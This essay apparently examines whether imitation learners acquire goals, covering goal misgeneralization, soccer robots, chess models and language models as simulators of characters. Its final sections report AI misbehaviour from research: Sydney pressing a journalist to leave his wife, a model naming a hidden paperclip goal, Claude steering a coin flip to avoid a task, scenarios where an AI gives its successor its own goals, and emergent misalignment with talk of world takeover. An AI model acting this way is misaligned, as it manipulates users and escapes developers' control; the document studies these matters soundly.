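He agrees about Kasparov, but points out that he has played chess against his young daughter and tried to lose without making it obvious. He failed because she did not see the trick he had left open for her. The moves in the two games could be similar. We can tell the players' goals apart because we know that one was a champion with $700,000 at stake and the other was a father who wanted his child to enjoy the game. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that connect such facts with goals *normative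 assumptions*, and claim that they cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

If we assume only that people usually do better than chance at what they have practised for years, we can rule out the account in Russell's example on which Kasparov wanted to lose. But the same assumption would lead us to misread the father, who had presumably practised too, and it does not rule out the accounts based on habit.

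Armstrong suggests that language models could supply the missing assumptions about what people want in various circumstances, because human writing is full of them. He gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a prompt in which Kasparov had made a poor queen move against Deep Blue with the prize at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

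These tests are weak evidence. The second question mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage her, which gives away most of the answer. A reader who repeated the tests got sensible answers from a version trained on human feedback, but not from the original model, so the useful assumptions may have depended on the people who gave the feedback as well as on the text. Armstrong adds that a model might use a phrase such as "human flourishing" well in writing and still have a different concept of it from people's. Even so, he concedes Russell's practical point, since the assumptions may be easy to obtain, but keeps the theoretical one, since they come from somewhere other than the behaviour being explained.

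Another reader proposed using facts about how people came to exist, such as natural selection, instead of normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea but thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not.

### Learners that pursued the wrong goal

An experiment with a robot arm at Stanford University illustrates the problem on a small scale. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) asked fifteen volunteers to teach the arm to reach for a target while avoiding a block and keeping low. Each volunteer steered the arm through five demonstrations. A program inferred how much the volunteer cared about each of these three aims, and the robot then trained in simulation on the inferred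 reward. The researchers tested the robot with the block or the target in a new position.

In many cases the arm did not reach for the target. Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019) describes one that "simply pointed straight up". Palan and colleagues found that the program had often given too much weight to avoiding the block. An invented example shows how demonstrations can allow this. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for each centimetre it moves towards the target and loses 2 for each centimetre it moves towards the block. In training, reaching brings it 30 centimetres closer to the target and 10 closer to the block, for a net gain of 10 points, so it reaches. If the block is then moved so that the same reach brings the arm 20 centimetres closer to it, reaching would lose 10 points, so the robot stays away. With a penalty of half a point per centimetre,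 the robot would reach in both layouts, so its behaviour in the training layout is consistent with either penalty.

Poor demonstrations were probably part of the cause too, because many volunteers found the arm hard to steer. In a simulated version of the task, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, which Palan and colleagues attributed to the low quality of the demonstrations.

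A learner can end up with the wrong goal even when it receives the correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and were rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before. *Goal misgeneralisation* is this competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

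The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agents may have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through it. In all 114 trials where the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it doubtful that the system as a whole had a single goal.

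In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys were later plentiful, they went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. Some people similarly keep saving money long after they have enough.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that went wrong by imitating its partner. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse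 than if it had moved at random, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

The agent was not rewarded for following its partner, but a separate part of its training had taught it to predict where its partner was, which may have made following easier to learn. Its reward gave it an incentive to care about the spheres, yet it behaved as though it cared about keeping up with its partner. The case is a warning that an agent may copy others without adopting their aims.

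In an experiment without reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. All ten fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask something, then answer". When told to evaluate 6 + 2, the model first asked for the value of 6. This experiment is closer to learning from demonstrations than the reinforcement learning ones, but it is weaker evidence of a goal, since the model may only have been continuing the pattern of the dialogue.

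A learner can acquire the wrong goal even when the right one is identifiable from its training. In another of their games, an agent collected apples for a reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and in longer games it kept gathering shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Its training had contained enough information to show that only apples were rewarded, but an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short games. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

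Langosco's and Shah's examples show what can happen to a learner that acquires a goal when two goals coincide in training. They mostly rely on reinforcement learning, so they do not show that imitation produces goals. Many were also built to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

Later work has focused on prevention. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on the altered levels, without any information about rewards there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own, and finds that this reduces goal misgeneralization. For a robot that attacks the east net, regret would be highest in second halves, so the method would train it on more of them. Selecting the levels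 with the lowest scores instead can fail, because some levels offer little reward however well the agent plays.

### What favours the right goal

Varied training helps if it includes situations where the right goal and the wrong ones lead to different behaviour. Langosco's training levels differed in almost every respect except the position of the coin, and the agents still learned to run to the right. They did much better when the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the levels. But it is hard to know what to vary, because designers would not have thought to include some changes, such as a pandemic. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns before a pandemic to book restaurant tables for a woman who likes to see her friends, and that keeps booking them when she wants video calls instead.

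A learner can infer some goals from failed attempts that it could not infer from successful ones, provided that it sees what the person does next. A football striker who hits the post and chases the rebound shows that they wanted more than to kick the ball. A striker who stops celebrating when the referee disallows the goal shows that they wanted more than to put the ball in the net. These inferences require some of Armstrong's normative assumptions, such as that people stop trying when they have what they want.

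Corrections and questions can give a learner information about situations that the demonstrations don't cover. If nobody has recorded the second half of a match, a coach can still show which goal is intended by choosing once between a ball in the east net and a ball in the west net. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough comparisons between possible stretches of play, including very short ones, would determine the reward for everything that can happen, if the coach's errors follow the exponential model. When Palan's group replaced four of the five demonstrations with fifteen questions about which of two movements was better, about 80 per cent of the volunteers preferred the resulting behaviour, according to Stanford University. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) develops this method, in which demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards before the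 questions begin. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could also keep every goal that fits its data and ask for help when those goals imply different actions. The east-net robot would then stop at the start of the second half and ask which way to shoot, though a robot that acted only when all its candidate goals implied the same action might hardly ever move.

A learner also needs to know what the demonstrator could do and see, and how long they were able to wait. If no player ever shoots from forty metres, the players may dislike long shots or be unable to make them. A robot with a stronger leg should take those shots only if the players were unable to. A bandaged foot is a constraint of the same kind, and so is limited patience, as the experiment with unknown discount factors showed.

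Finally, the program needs a sound model of human error. A striker who overestimates his chances from long range will keep shooting from there, and a program that models errors only as random slips will infer that he likes long shots. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people are more complicated than any of the standard models, and work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before the inferred reward goes wrong. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) tested the effect of wrong assumptions in a small grid world. When the program was wrong about whether the demonstrator was still learning the task, the probability it gave to the true reward barely rose above 4 per cent, although this improved with time if a demonstrator mistaken for an expert later became one. An error in one detail of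 how the demonstrator learned did much less harm.

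## What machines have learned from human soccer and chess

Engineers have trained real soccer robots on demonstrations since at least 2007. The robots that can score got the aim of scoring from a reward or command that engineers supplied, and learned only movements from the people they copied. The robots that learned from demonstrations alone have not yet tried to score. Chess programs have copied far more human play, and some beat the people they learned from, but these wins are poor evidence that the programs are trying to win.

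### Where soccer robots get the aim of scoring

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to play two-against-two soccer. The human data was an hour and three quarters of motion capture of people acting out scenes from soccer matches with a ball, which the recordings did not track. The researchers cut the recordings into snippets of four to eight seconds, trained a separate policy to reproduce each one, and merged these policies into a single controller for the whole body. The controller could move like a soccer player but had no information about where the ball was.

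The ball and the rewards first appeared in the second stage of training, when the players practised four drills. Success in the shooting drill meant getting the ball into the goal within three touches. The researchers then trained another network to copy the best shooters from this drill, but withheld the goal's position so that it would learn kicking in general. The copy therefore kicked like a good shooter but could not aim. In the third stage, the players competed in matches for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with some extra rewards to speed up learning. Those who used the copy as a guide had to learn from these rewards where to send the ball.

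*Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a similar division of labour on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The researchers recorded 13 human kicks, ten standard and three in the style of famous players. The robot first learned to reproduce these kicks, with rewards for matching the human's posture and speed. At this stage, a kick that missed the ball would have earned as much as one that scored. The researchers then varied the ball's position and added rewards for touching it with the correct foot, sending it towards the goal and hitting it hard enough.

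In simulation, the robot scored with 91.3 per cent of its kicks when the ball was stationary and 71.9 per cent when it was rolling. In one set of trials on the real robot, 15 of 15 kicks succeeded on hard ground and 14 of 15 on grass, though these came from only three ball positions, and the robot did worse in a few places where it had to turn a long way. The human kicks made a large difference, since a robot trained in simulation with rewards but no human kicks scored with only 33.0 per cent of stationary balls. The robot learned a good way to swing its leg from the human kicks, but the rewards determined the purpose of the swing.

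In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (November 2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues used about two and a half hours of human soccer movements to train one policy to run, dribble, trap and kick. An outside command tells the robot which skill to use and how the ball should move, and the rewards depend on whether the robot complies, so any aim of scoring would come from whoever sends the commands. In simulation, the robot kicked successfully 97.0 per cent of the time. A robot trained with the same rewards but no human movements managed 94.0 per cent and was better at trapping passes, but it never learned to dribble and it moved less like a person. Human data can therefore make a difficult skill learnable as well as making it look natural.

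A robot can also acquire the aim of scoring without copying any human play. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoids with 20 joints to play one against one. The rewards favoured scoring and not conceding, and the robot trained against earlier versions of itself. In ten simulated trials where a motionless opponent had the ball, the robot first walked to a spot between the ball and its own goal, then approached the ball. When the opponent stood elsewhere, the robot went straight for the ball. Nobody had demonstrated this blocking, or the robot's way of turning, a spin on the corner of one foot that is four times as fast as the standard scripted turn. On a real pitch, the robot walked around an opponent standing in its path and scored in nine trials out of ten.

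This looks much more like a goal than anything the copied movements produced, since the robot found its own means and changed them to suit the opponent. But the reward alone was not enough to produce it. When the researchers tried to train everything at once, the robot either rolled along the ground or stood upright and never learned to score. They had to teach it to get up and to shoot as separate skills first, and they steered it towards a scripted movement for getting up. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls the move to reinforcement learning for whole sequences of play a major shift in humanoid soccer. Human movements help in such training because the robot has to search much less for a way to stay on its feet.

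### Soccer by imitation alone

Two groups have tried to teach soccer without reward, and both used a machine as the demonstrator. In 2007, Grollman and Jenkins taught a Sony robot dog to walk, approach a ball and trap it under its chin (*Learning Robot Soccer from Demonstration*). A hand-written program demonstrated each skill, and a person switched the program on whenever the dog went wrong.

The robot dog learned to walk and to trap the ball, but at first it could not learn to approach the ball and then trap it. Its sensor readings were sometimes the same whether the teaching program was looking for the ball or trapping it, so the same readings called for two different actions. The dog learned the task only after Grollman and Jenkins added a label, "seeking" or "trapping", to both its input and its output, which let it change the label itself. The label is, in a small way, information about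 an aim, and the dog needed it because the sensor readings did not always show which aim applied. Grollman and Jenkins left kicking the ball into the goal for later work.

*SoccerDiffusion* (Vahl, Griepenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real counterpart to the imaginary robot that watches thousands of matches. It is a network trained on about 15 hours of recordings from official matches of RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. The network receives camera images, joint positions, the robot's tilt and the state of the match, and outputs joint commands. The demonstrators were robots running conventional software, which did try to score.

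The trained robot walks, turns and kicks. The researchers pushed it to the ground 40 times, and it got up 38 times, occasionally after a few attempts. But it showed no sign of kicking on purpose or of positioning itself on the pitch. It turns its head from side to side, a movement the demonstrators used to work out where they were. It does not follow the ball with its head, because the demonstrators did not either. Once it is standing still, it tends to stay still, probably because the recordings contain many robots standing still. Some cars trained by behavioral cloning have the same fault and stay stopped.

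Vahl and colleagues point out that fifteen hours of play may be too little, or the network too small. They add that in team play most robots are not heading for the ball at any given moment, which makes the pattern harder to learn. The network also received only the last second of images, so it could hardly have followed an attack. The experiment therefore leaves open whether imitation can pass on the aim of scoring. Its result is consistent with the description-length argument that finding an aim takes far more data than learning habits.

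### Chess players, errors included

Chess can supply far more data. People have played over a billion games on the website Lichess, which records every move along with the players' ratings. A player's rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, and the average on Lichess is about 1500.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used human chess games to build Maia, a set of nine networks that predict what move a person will play. Each network trained on 12 million games between players in one band of ratings, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The best network predicted 52.9 per cent of moves correctly, compared with at most 46.0 per cent for Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, and 41.1 per cent for Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close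 to the level it had trained on. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

When the researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish, a strong chess program, could search, it lost more games but did not become better at predicting weak players' moves. Its strongest versions predicted players at almost every level better than its weaker versions did. Weak players therefore do not simply pursue the same aim as strong players with less calculation, and a program that models them has to learn their particular errors.

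Besides predicting moves, Maia learned to estimate which player would win. The researchers also tried a version that made more use of these estimates by exploring a few continuations before choosing a move. Its predictions of human moves were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. People also look ahead, but evidently not in the way this search does. As with GAIL, training a system to match people discourages it from doing better than they do.

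Later work has used the same measure. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 per cent improvement over Maia in prediction.

### Beating the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate weak players can outplay them. They trained three language models on the written moves of Lichess games, leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received no board, rules or reward. The first two reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not outplay the players it learned from.

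The first two models managed this only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as its prediction says a player would. At a lower temperature τ, it usually plays each move with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ)

where p is the original probability. Likely moves become more likely and unlikely ones all but disappear. The best ratings came at a temperature of 0.001, where the model nearly always plays the move it considers most probable.

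A hypothetical position shows why this can help. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move. The other 60 per cent might split evenly among six different mistakes, or they might all make the same one.

| Temperature | Best move, six different mistakes (%) | Best move, one shared mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 16 |

Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players. When they make different mistakes, the best move gets the most votes even though most of them missed it, but a mistake they share becomes more likely.

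Zhang and colleagues proved that at temperature 1 a perfect imitator cannot do better than its best demonstrator if all the demonstrators are equally likely to have supplied any given move, because its average result is then the average of theirs. They also proved that a low temperature is enough for the imitator to surpass a single demonstrator who makes random errors, or several who are each good in different positions.

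The games fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by over 5 points in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably well until he makes one bad blunder, and the vote removes that blunder. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its data were not varied enough. In common positions, players rated up to 1000 chose from the widest range of moves, those rated up to 1300 from a narrower range, and those rated up to 1500 from the narrowest. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the shortcomings of a player rated 1500 are not random. Three models are too few to test this idea well, though a simple artificial task showed the same dependence on variety.

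None of this requires the model to have the goal of winning. The network is the same at every temperature, and only the rule for choosing among its predictions changes. The same improvement occurs in tasks with nothing to win. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about a fifth of them. A language model trained on what the experts wrote completed over 80 per cent of the facts correctly at temperature 0, because the experts' errors were independent and their correct answers agreed.

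Abreu and colleagues describe two more ways a model can outperform its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn each subject from those who are good at it. It may also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer alone. Both ways require varied sources, but the model doesn't need an aim. For example, a soccer robot could learn headers from one player and free kicks from another and become better than either without trying to win.

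A winning move that none of the demonstrators would have considered, like the soccer robot's shot from forty metres, would be better evidence that the learner has acquired a goal. Zhang and colleagues say their results contain no evidence of solutions beyond those of a human expert, and a chess model rated 1500 plays at only an average level.

### When the likely move is a bad one

A model that predicts players' moves and a model that tries to win should choose different moves in positions where players are likely to make mistakes. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined such positions in models trained to predict the next character in the written record of 16 million Lichess games.

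Karvonen first tested whether the models represent the chessboard internally. He used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict some piece of information from a network's internal activity. In the larger model, the probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with about 75 per cent in a model with random weights. To find out whether the model used this information, he erased a piece from its internal representation of the board without changing the written record of the game. Before the change, only 40.5 per cent of the model's moves would have been legal with the piece gone, mostly because many of them moved that piece. After the change, 92.0 per cent of its moves were legal on the altered board.

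Another probe could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050, with an accuracy of 90.5 per cent against 69.3 per cent for random weights. The model had never received the ratings. It had learned to estimate skill because doing so helps to predict the next move. Karvonen subtracted the model's average activity in games between weak players from its average activity in games between strong ones, and used the difference to raise or lower the skill at which the model played. These are its win rates against the weakest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win:

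| Start of the game | Unchanged (%) | Skill raised (%) | Skill lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The second row, which is the important one, shows that the unchanged model won far less often after twenty random moves. Its skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as weak, which is reasonable because random moves look like very bad play. The model then apparently continued as very bad players would. Raising the skill setting restored about half of the lost win rate, so the model had been playing worse than it could, whereas a player who wanted to win would have used all his ability to recover.

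Some of the remaining loss may have come from the unfamiliar positions, which random play may have made hard for anyone. Even so, this is the strongest evidence from these chess studies that an imitator can know how to play well and still play badly because bad play is the better prediction. It counts against the idea that the model always aims to win. But bad players want to win too, and a model that adopted both the aims and the limitations of the player it was imitating would behave the same way, so Karvonen's experiment does not rule out that possibility.

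### Strange boards and altered plans

Another test uses chess positions unlike any in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network by behavioural cloning on more than 500 million positions, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated best. They removed every position with more pieces of a kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles with the removed kinds of position, close to the 58.8 per cent it solved of ordinary puzzles.

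The network did much worse on artificial boards where White had up to fifteen knights, two to four rooks and a king against a lone black king. It still made a legal move 90.2 per cent of the time, but only 13.8 per cent of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best. This measure is harsh, because a player with fifteen knights probably has dozens of good moves. A more informative measure would be how often the network went on to give checkmate, and by how many different routes.

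Mészáros and colleagues also tried two variants of chess. Chess960 shuffles the pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the aim unchanged. The network adapted to some extent, though it remained weaker than programs that search explicitly. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Chess960 is the better test of whether the network has a goal, because a player whose only goal was checkmate would have nothing to aim for as Black in Horde, just like a player with no goal.

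Copying Stockfish is also less informative for this purpose. Stockfish hardly ever makes human mistakes, so predicting its move and finding a winning move are nearly always the same task. A network trained on ordinary players would be more revealing. If it played strange positions better than those players could, even at temperature 1, where it samples moves instead of always choosing the most likely one, averaging out the players' mistakes would not explain its success.

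Researchers can also intervene in the network while it chooses a move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, did this with the network in Leela, which did not learn from human games. Cruz found information in the network about moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the information about the seventh was faint. In puzzles with two promising lines of play, Cruz corrupted the network's information about the squares important to one line, and the network often switched to the other. A system with a goal would behave this way, and Cruz caused the switch by altering the network's plan while leaving the board unchanged.

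The corresponding experiment on an imitator of human players would also have to change the aim. Researchers would need to find the part of the network that represented winning and reverse it, so that being checkmated counted as success. A network that pursued outcomes should then lose skilfully, for example by leading its king into danger and declining captures that would save it. A network that had merely become worse at chess would blunder at random and sometimes win by accident. Karvonen's lowered skill setting cut the win rate to 11.9 per cent, but a win rate cannot distinguish these two cases. The moves themselves might, provided that the network was good at losing on purpose, which Kasparov did poorly against his daughter.

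## Goals in language models trained on human text

Karvonen's chess model learned to estimate players' skill because the estimate helped it predict their moves. Estimating what writers want could similarly help a model trained on ordinary text predict what they write next. An advertisement and an apology may open with the same sentence but continue differently because their writers want different things.

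Russell's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 described language models as imitation learners that copy people's decisions about which word to use. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) also counts next-word prediction as arguably a form of imitation. But it borrows a distinction from developmental psychology between *emulation*, which reproduces a person's actions and their outcomes, and *true imitation*, in which the learner also models the intention behind the actions. The paper suggests that language models may only emulate, which might explain why they need so much text. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion words and word fragments, while the average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words. This difference is weak evidence that models only emulate, because a child can also see what people are doing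 as they speak, and a model that inferred intentions from text alone might need just as much text.

### Goals as modes of writing

Russell's examples of what writers want include winning an argument, selling a product, gaining high office and getting someone to marry them. He expected a model to learn each goal as a "mode" of writing, just as a multilingual model learns a separate mode for each language even when its training text mixes them. When something in a conversation activates a mode, the model tends to choose words that achieve the corresponding goal.

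Probability theory offers one way to make this precise. If g stands for a writer's possible goal, a good predictor could use

P(next word | text so far) = the sum over all g of P(g | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, g)

Suppose that half of all letters about global warming warn of it and half call it a hoax, and that the next word is "lie" in 1 per cent of the warnings and 11 per cent of the hoax letters. The model then gives "lie" a probability of 6 per cent. If the phrase "so-called experts" now appears, and it is nine times as common in the hoax letters, the probability that the writer is calling global warming a hoax rises to 90 per cent, and the probability of "lie" rises to 10 per cent. The model has in effect switched modes, although only its estimate of who was writing has changed.

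The goals a language model acquires by imitating human text need not be consistent. Russell pointed out that a model may try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A model whose aim changes with the user in this way hardly counts as having a goal for what people believe about global warming.

Russell's main example is a conversation in February 2023 between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its search engine, Bing. Something in the conversation seemed to activate a "marry me" mode. For pages, Sydney declared its love for Roose and argued that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to the subject of love.

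Sydney persisted when Roose resisted, which makes this better evidence than a single proposal would be. However, its methods hardly changed. It kept declaring love and insisting that his marriage was loveless, and each declaration became part of the text it was continuing, which made another more likely. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then clearing the model's memory of them. The episode supports the claim that models act as if they had a writer's goal when they continue text that resembles that writer's, but it is poor evidence that the model would pursue the goal by new means. It also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, because Sydney was a finished chatbot and not a model that had only been through pretraining.

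### Where the soccer comparison weakens

Soccer has one public aim and a visible score. Players differ in skill and temper, but nearly all of them want to score, so a learner that looks for what their play has in common has some chance of finding that aim. Language models learn from text by millions of people whose aims conflict and often go unstated, and the text seldom records whether a writer succeeded. A learner that looked for an aim common to all of this text might find little more than a wish to be understood.

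A robot trained to imitate soccer players from both teams has to identify its own team before it can predict which way to kick, and it can do so from the shirts. A language model has to infer the writer's goals from the text of each document, and there are far more than two possibilities.

The aims expressed in a text can differ from its writer's, especially in fiction. A novelist who writes a murderer's threats wants to sell a book or frighten a reader, not to see anyone dead. A model that learned to continue the threats would have to represent the murderer's aim, and perhaps the novelist's too, and it could adopt either or neither.

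Training text for a language model also includes stories, warnings and news about AI systems, and the model may learn from them how a system like itself behaves. A robot trained on recordings of human soccer players gets no comparable information about robots.

### The model as an author of characters

These differences favour the view that a language model plays characters and has no fixed goal of its own. Jacob Andreas (2022), Murray Shanahan and his colleagues (2023) and others developed this view. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters *personas*. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users interact with.

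In one example, a story has Linda ask a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A pretrained model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, a model needs information about what both characters want and what the story's author is trying to do. Representing goals in this way is the weakest of the three meanings of acquiring a goal, and it gives no reason to think that the model cares who gets the job.

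The Assistant begins partly as an imitation too. Russell explained that ChatGPT's later training started with thousands of conversations between pairs of paid people, one of whom pretended to be a machine and answered politely and helpfully. The model learned to predict those answers. People then ranked the model's own answers so that reinforcement learning could favour the better ones.

Some of the Assistant's stranger behaviour seems to come from pretraining. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 continue a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, it named making paperclips as the goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training after pretraining would have encouraged that goal. The model probably chose a typical secret for an AI character. A confession like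 this therefore tells us about the stories in the training text, and is hardly any evidence that the model would try to make paperclips.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether characters account for all of a model's goals. On one view they discuss, the network is like a simulator with no aims, and any goals belong to the characters inside it. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. A third possibility is that later training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to swap a dull character for a livelier one whenever a user seemed bored. The system would then have a goal by the definition used here, because it would keep changing its means until it got the user's attention, even if no character wanted that attention.

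They also report a test that separates the two stages of training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will assign a task that the model tends to prefer, a problem about dice. If it lands tails, the user will assign one that it tends to avoid, a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It still tended to choose the preferred task's side across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The pretrained model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

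This preference therefore came from later training. The result also extends slightly beyond familiar situations, because later training had taught the model to write the Assistant's replies, and here it was completing the user's message. The word it chose would determine which task it had to do if the text continued. But Marks and colleagues note that the Assistant's traits may appear in everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out well for the Assistant. One could test whether the model was instead pursuing an outcome by preventing it from getting that outcome easily, for example by having the coin land on tails, and seeing whether it looked for another way to avoid the task.

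### Pretraining on stories about AI

If models learn from text how AI systems behave, changing that text should change what they do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable weights, on about 550 billion words and pieces of words. One model received ordinary web text, and another received such text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

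The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, with an instruction that it was an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of bad choices after pretraining alone:

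| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles (%) | Scenarios from textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

A model that picked at random would choose badly 50 per cent of the time. The extra documents about bad behaviour therefore moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance, and had no effect on its choices in the scenarios from textbooks. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover. So the study is weak evidence that documents about bad behaviour make models dangerous, and much better evidence that examples of good behaviour change the choices models make.

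Later training reduced the effect but did not remove it. After all four models went through the same further training, the researchers tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

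When documents about good behaviour were added only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, and about a tenth as many were used, the finished model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when such documents had been present throughout. If half a billion tokens at the end can produce most of the effect, the tendency is easy to instil and may be just as easy to replace.

The study by Tice and colleagues is the clearest evidence here about pretraining, because they varied only the training text. It supports the claims that a model represents how AI systems behave and that it acts accordingly when told it is an AI system. It does not test whether models pursue outcomes, because choosing between two written options requires no planning. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for longer tasks. They also trained only one model per condition because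 of the cost.

Many of the documents only described the well-behaved AI's actions, so the models did not have to learn by copying them. Marks and colleagues report a purer case, in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A language model can therefore acquire a tendency from descriptions of it, unlike a robot that learns only from recordings of matches.

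### Copying insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues took a safety-trained model and trained it further, by ordinary imitation, on demonstrations of insecure computer code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored". It also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

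Training a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly in general. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such code. Someone who slips security flaws into a program without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on that behaviour makes the Assistant more like such a person. Training on the same code does not cause the general bad behaviour when the user's message in each example explicitly asks for insecure code.

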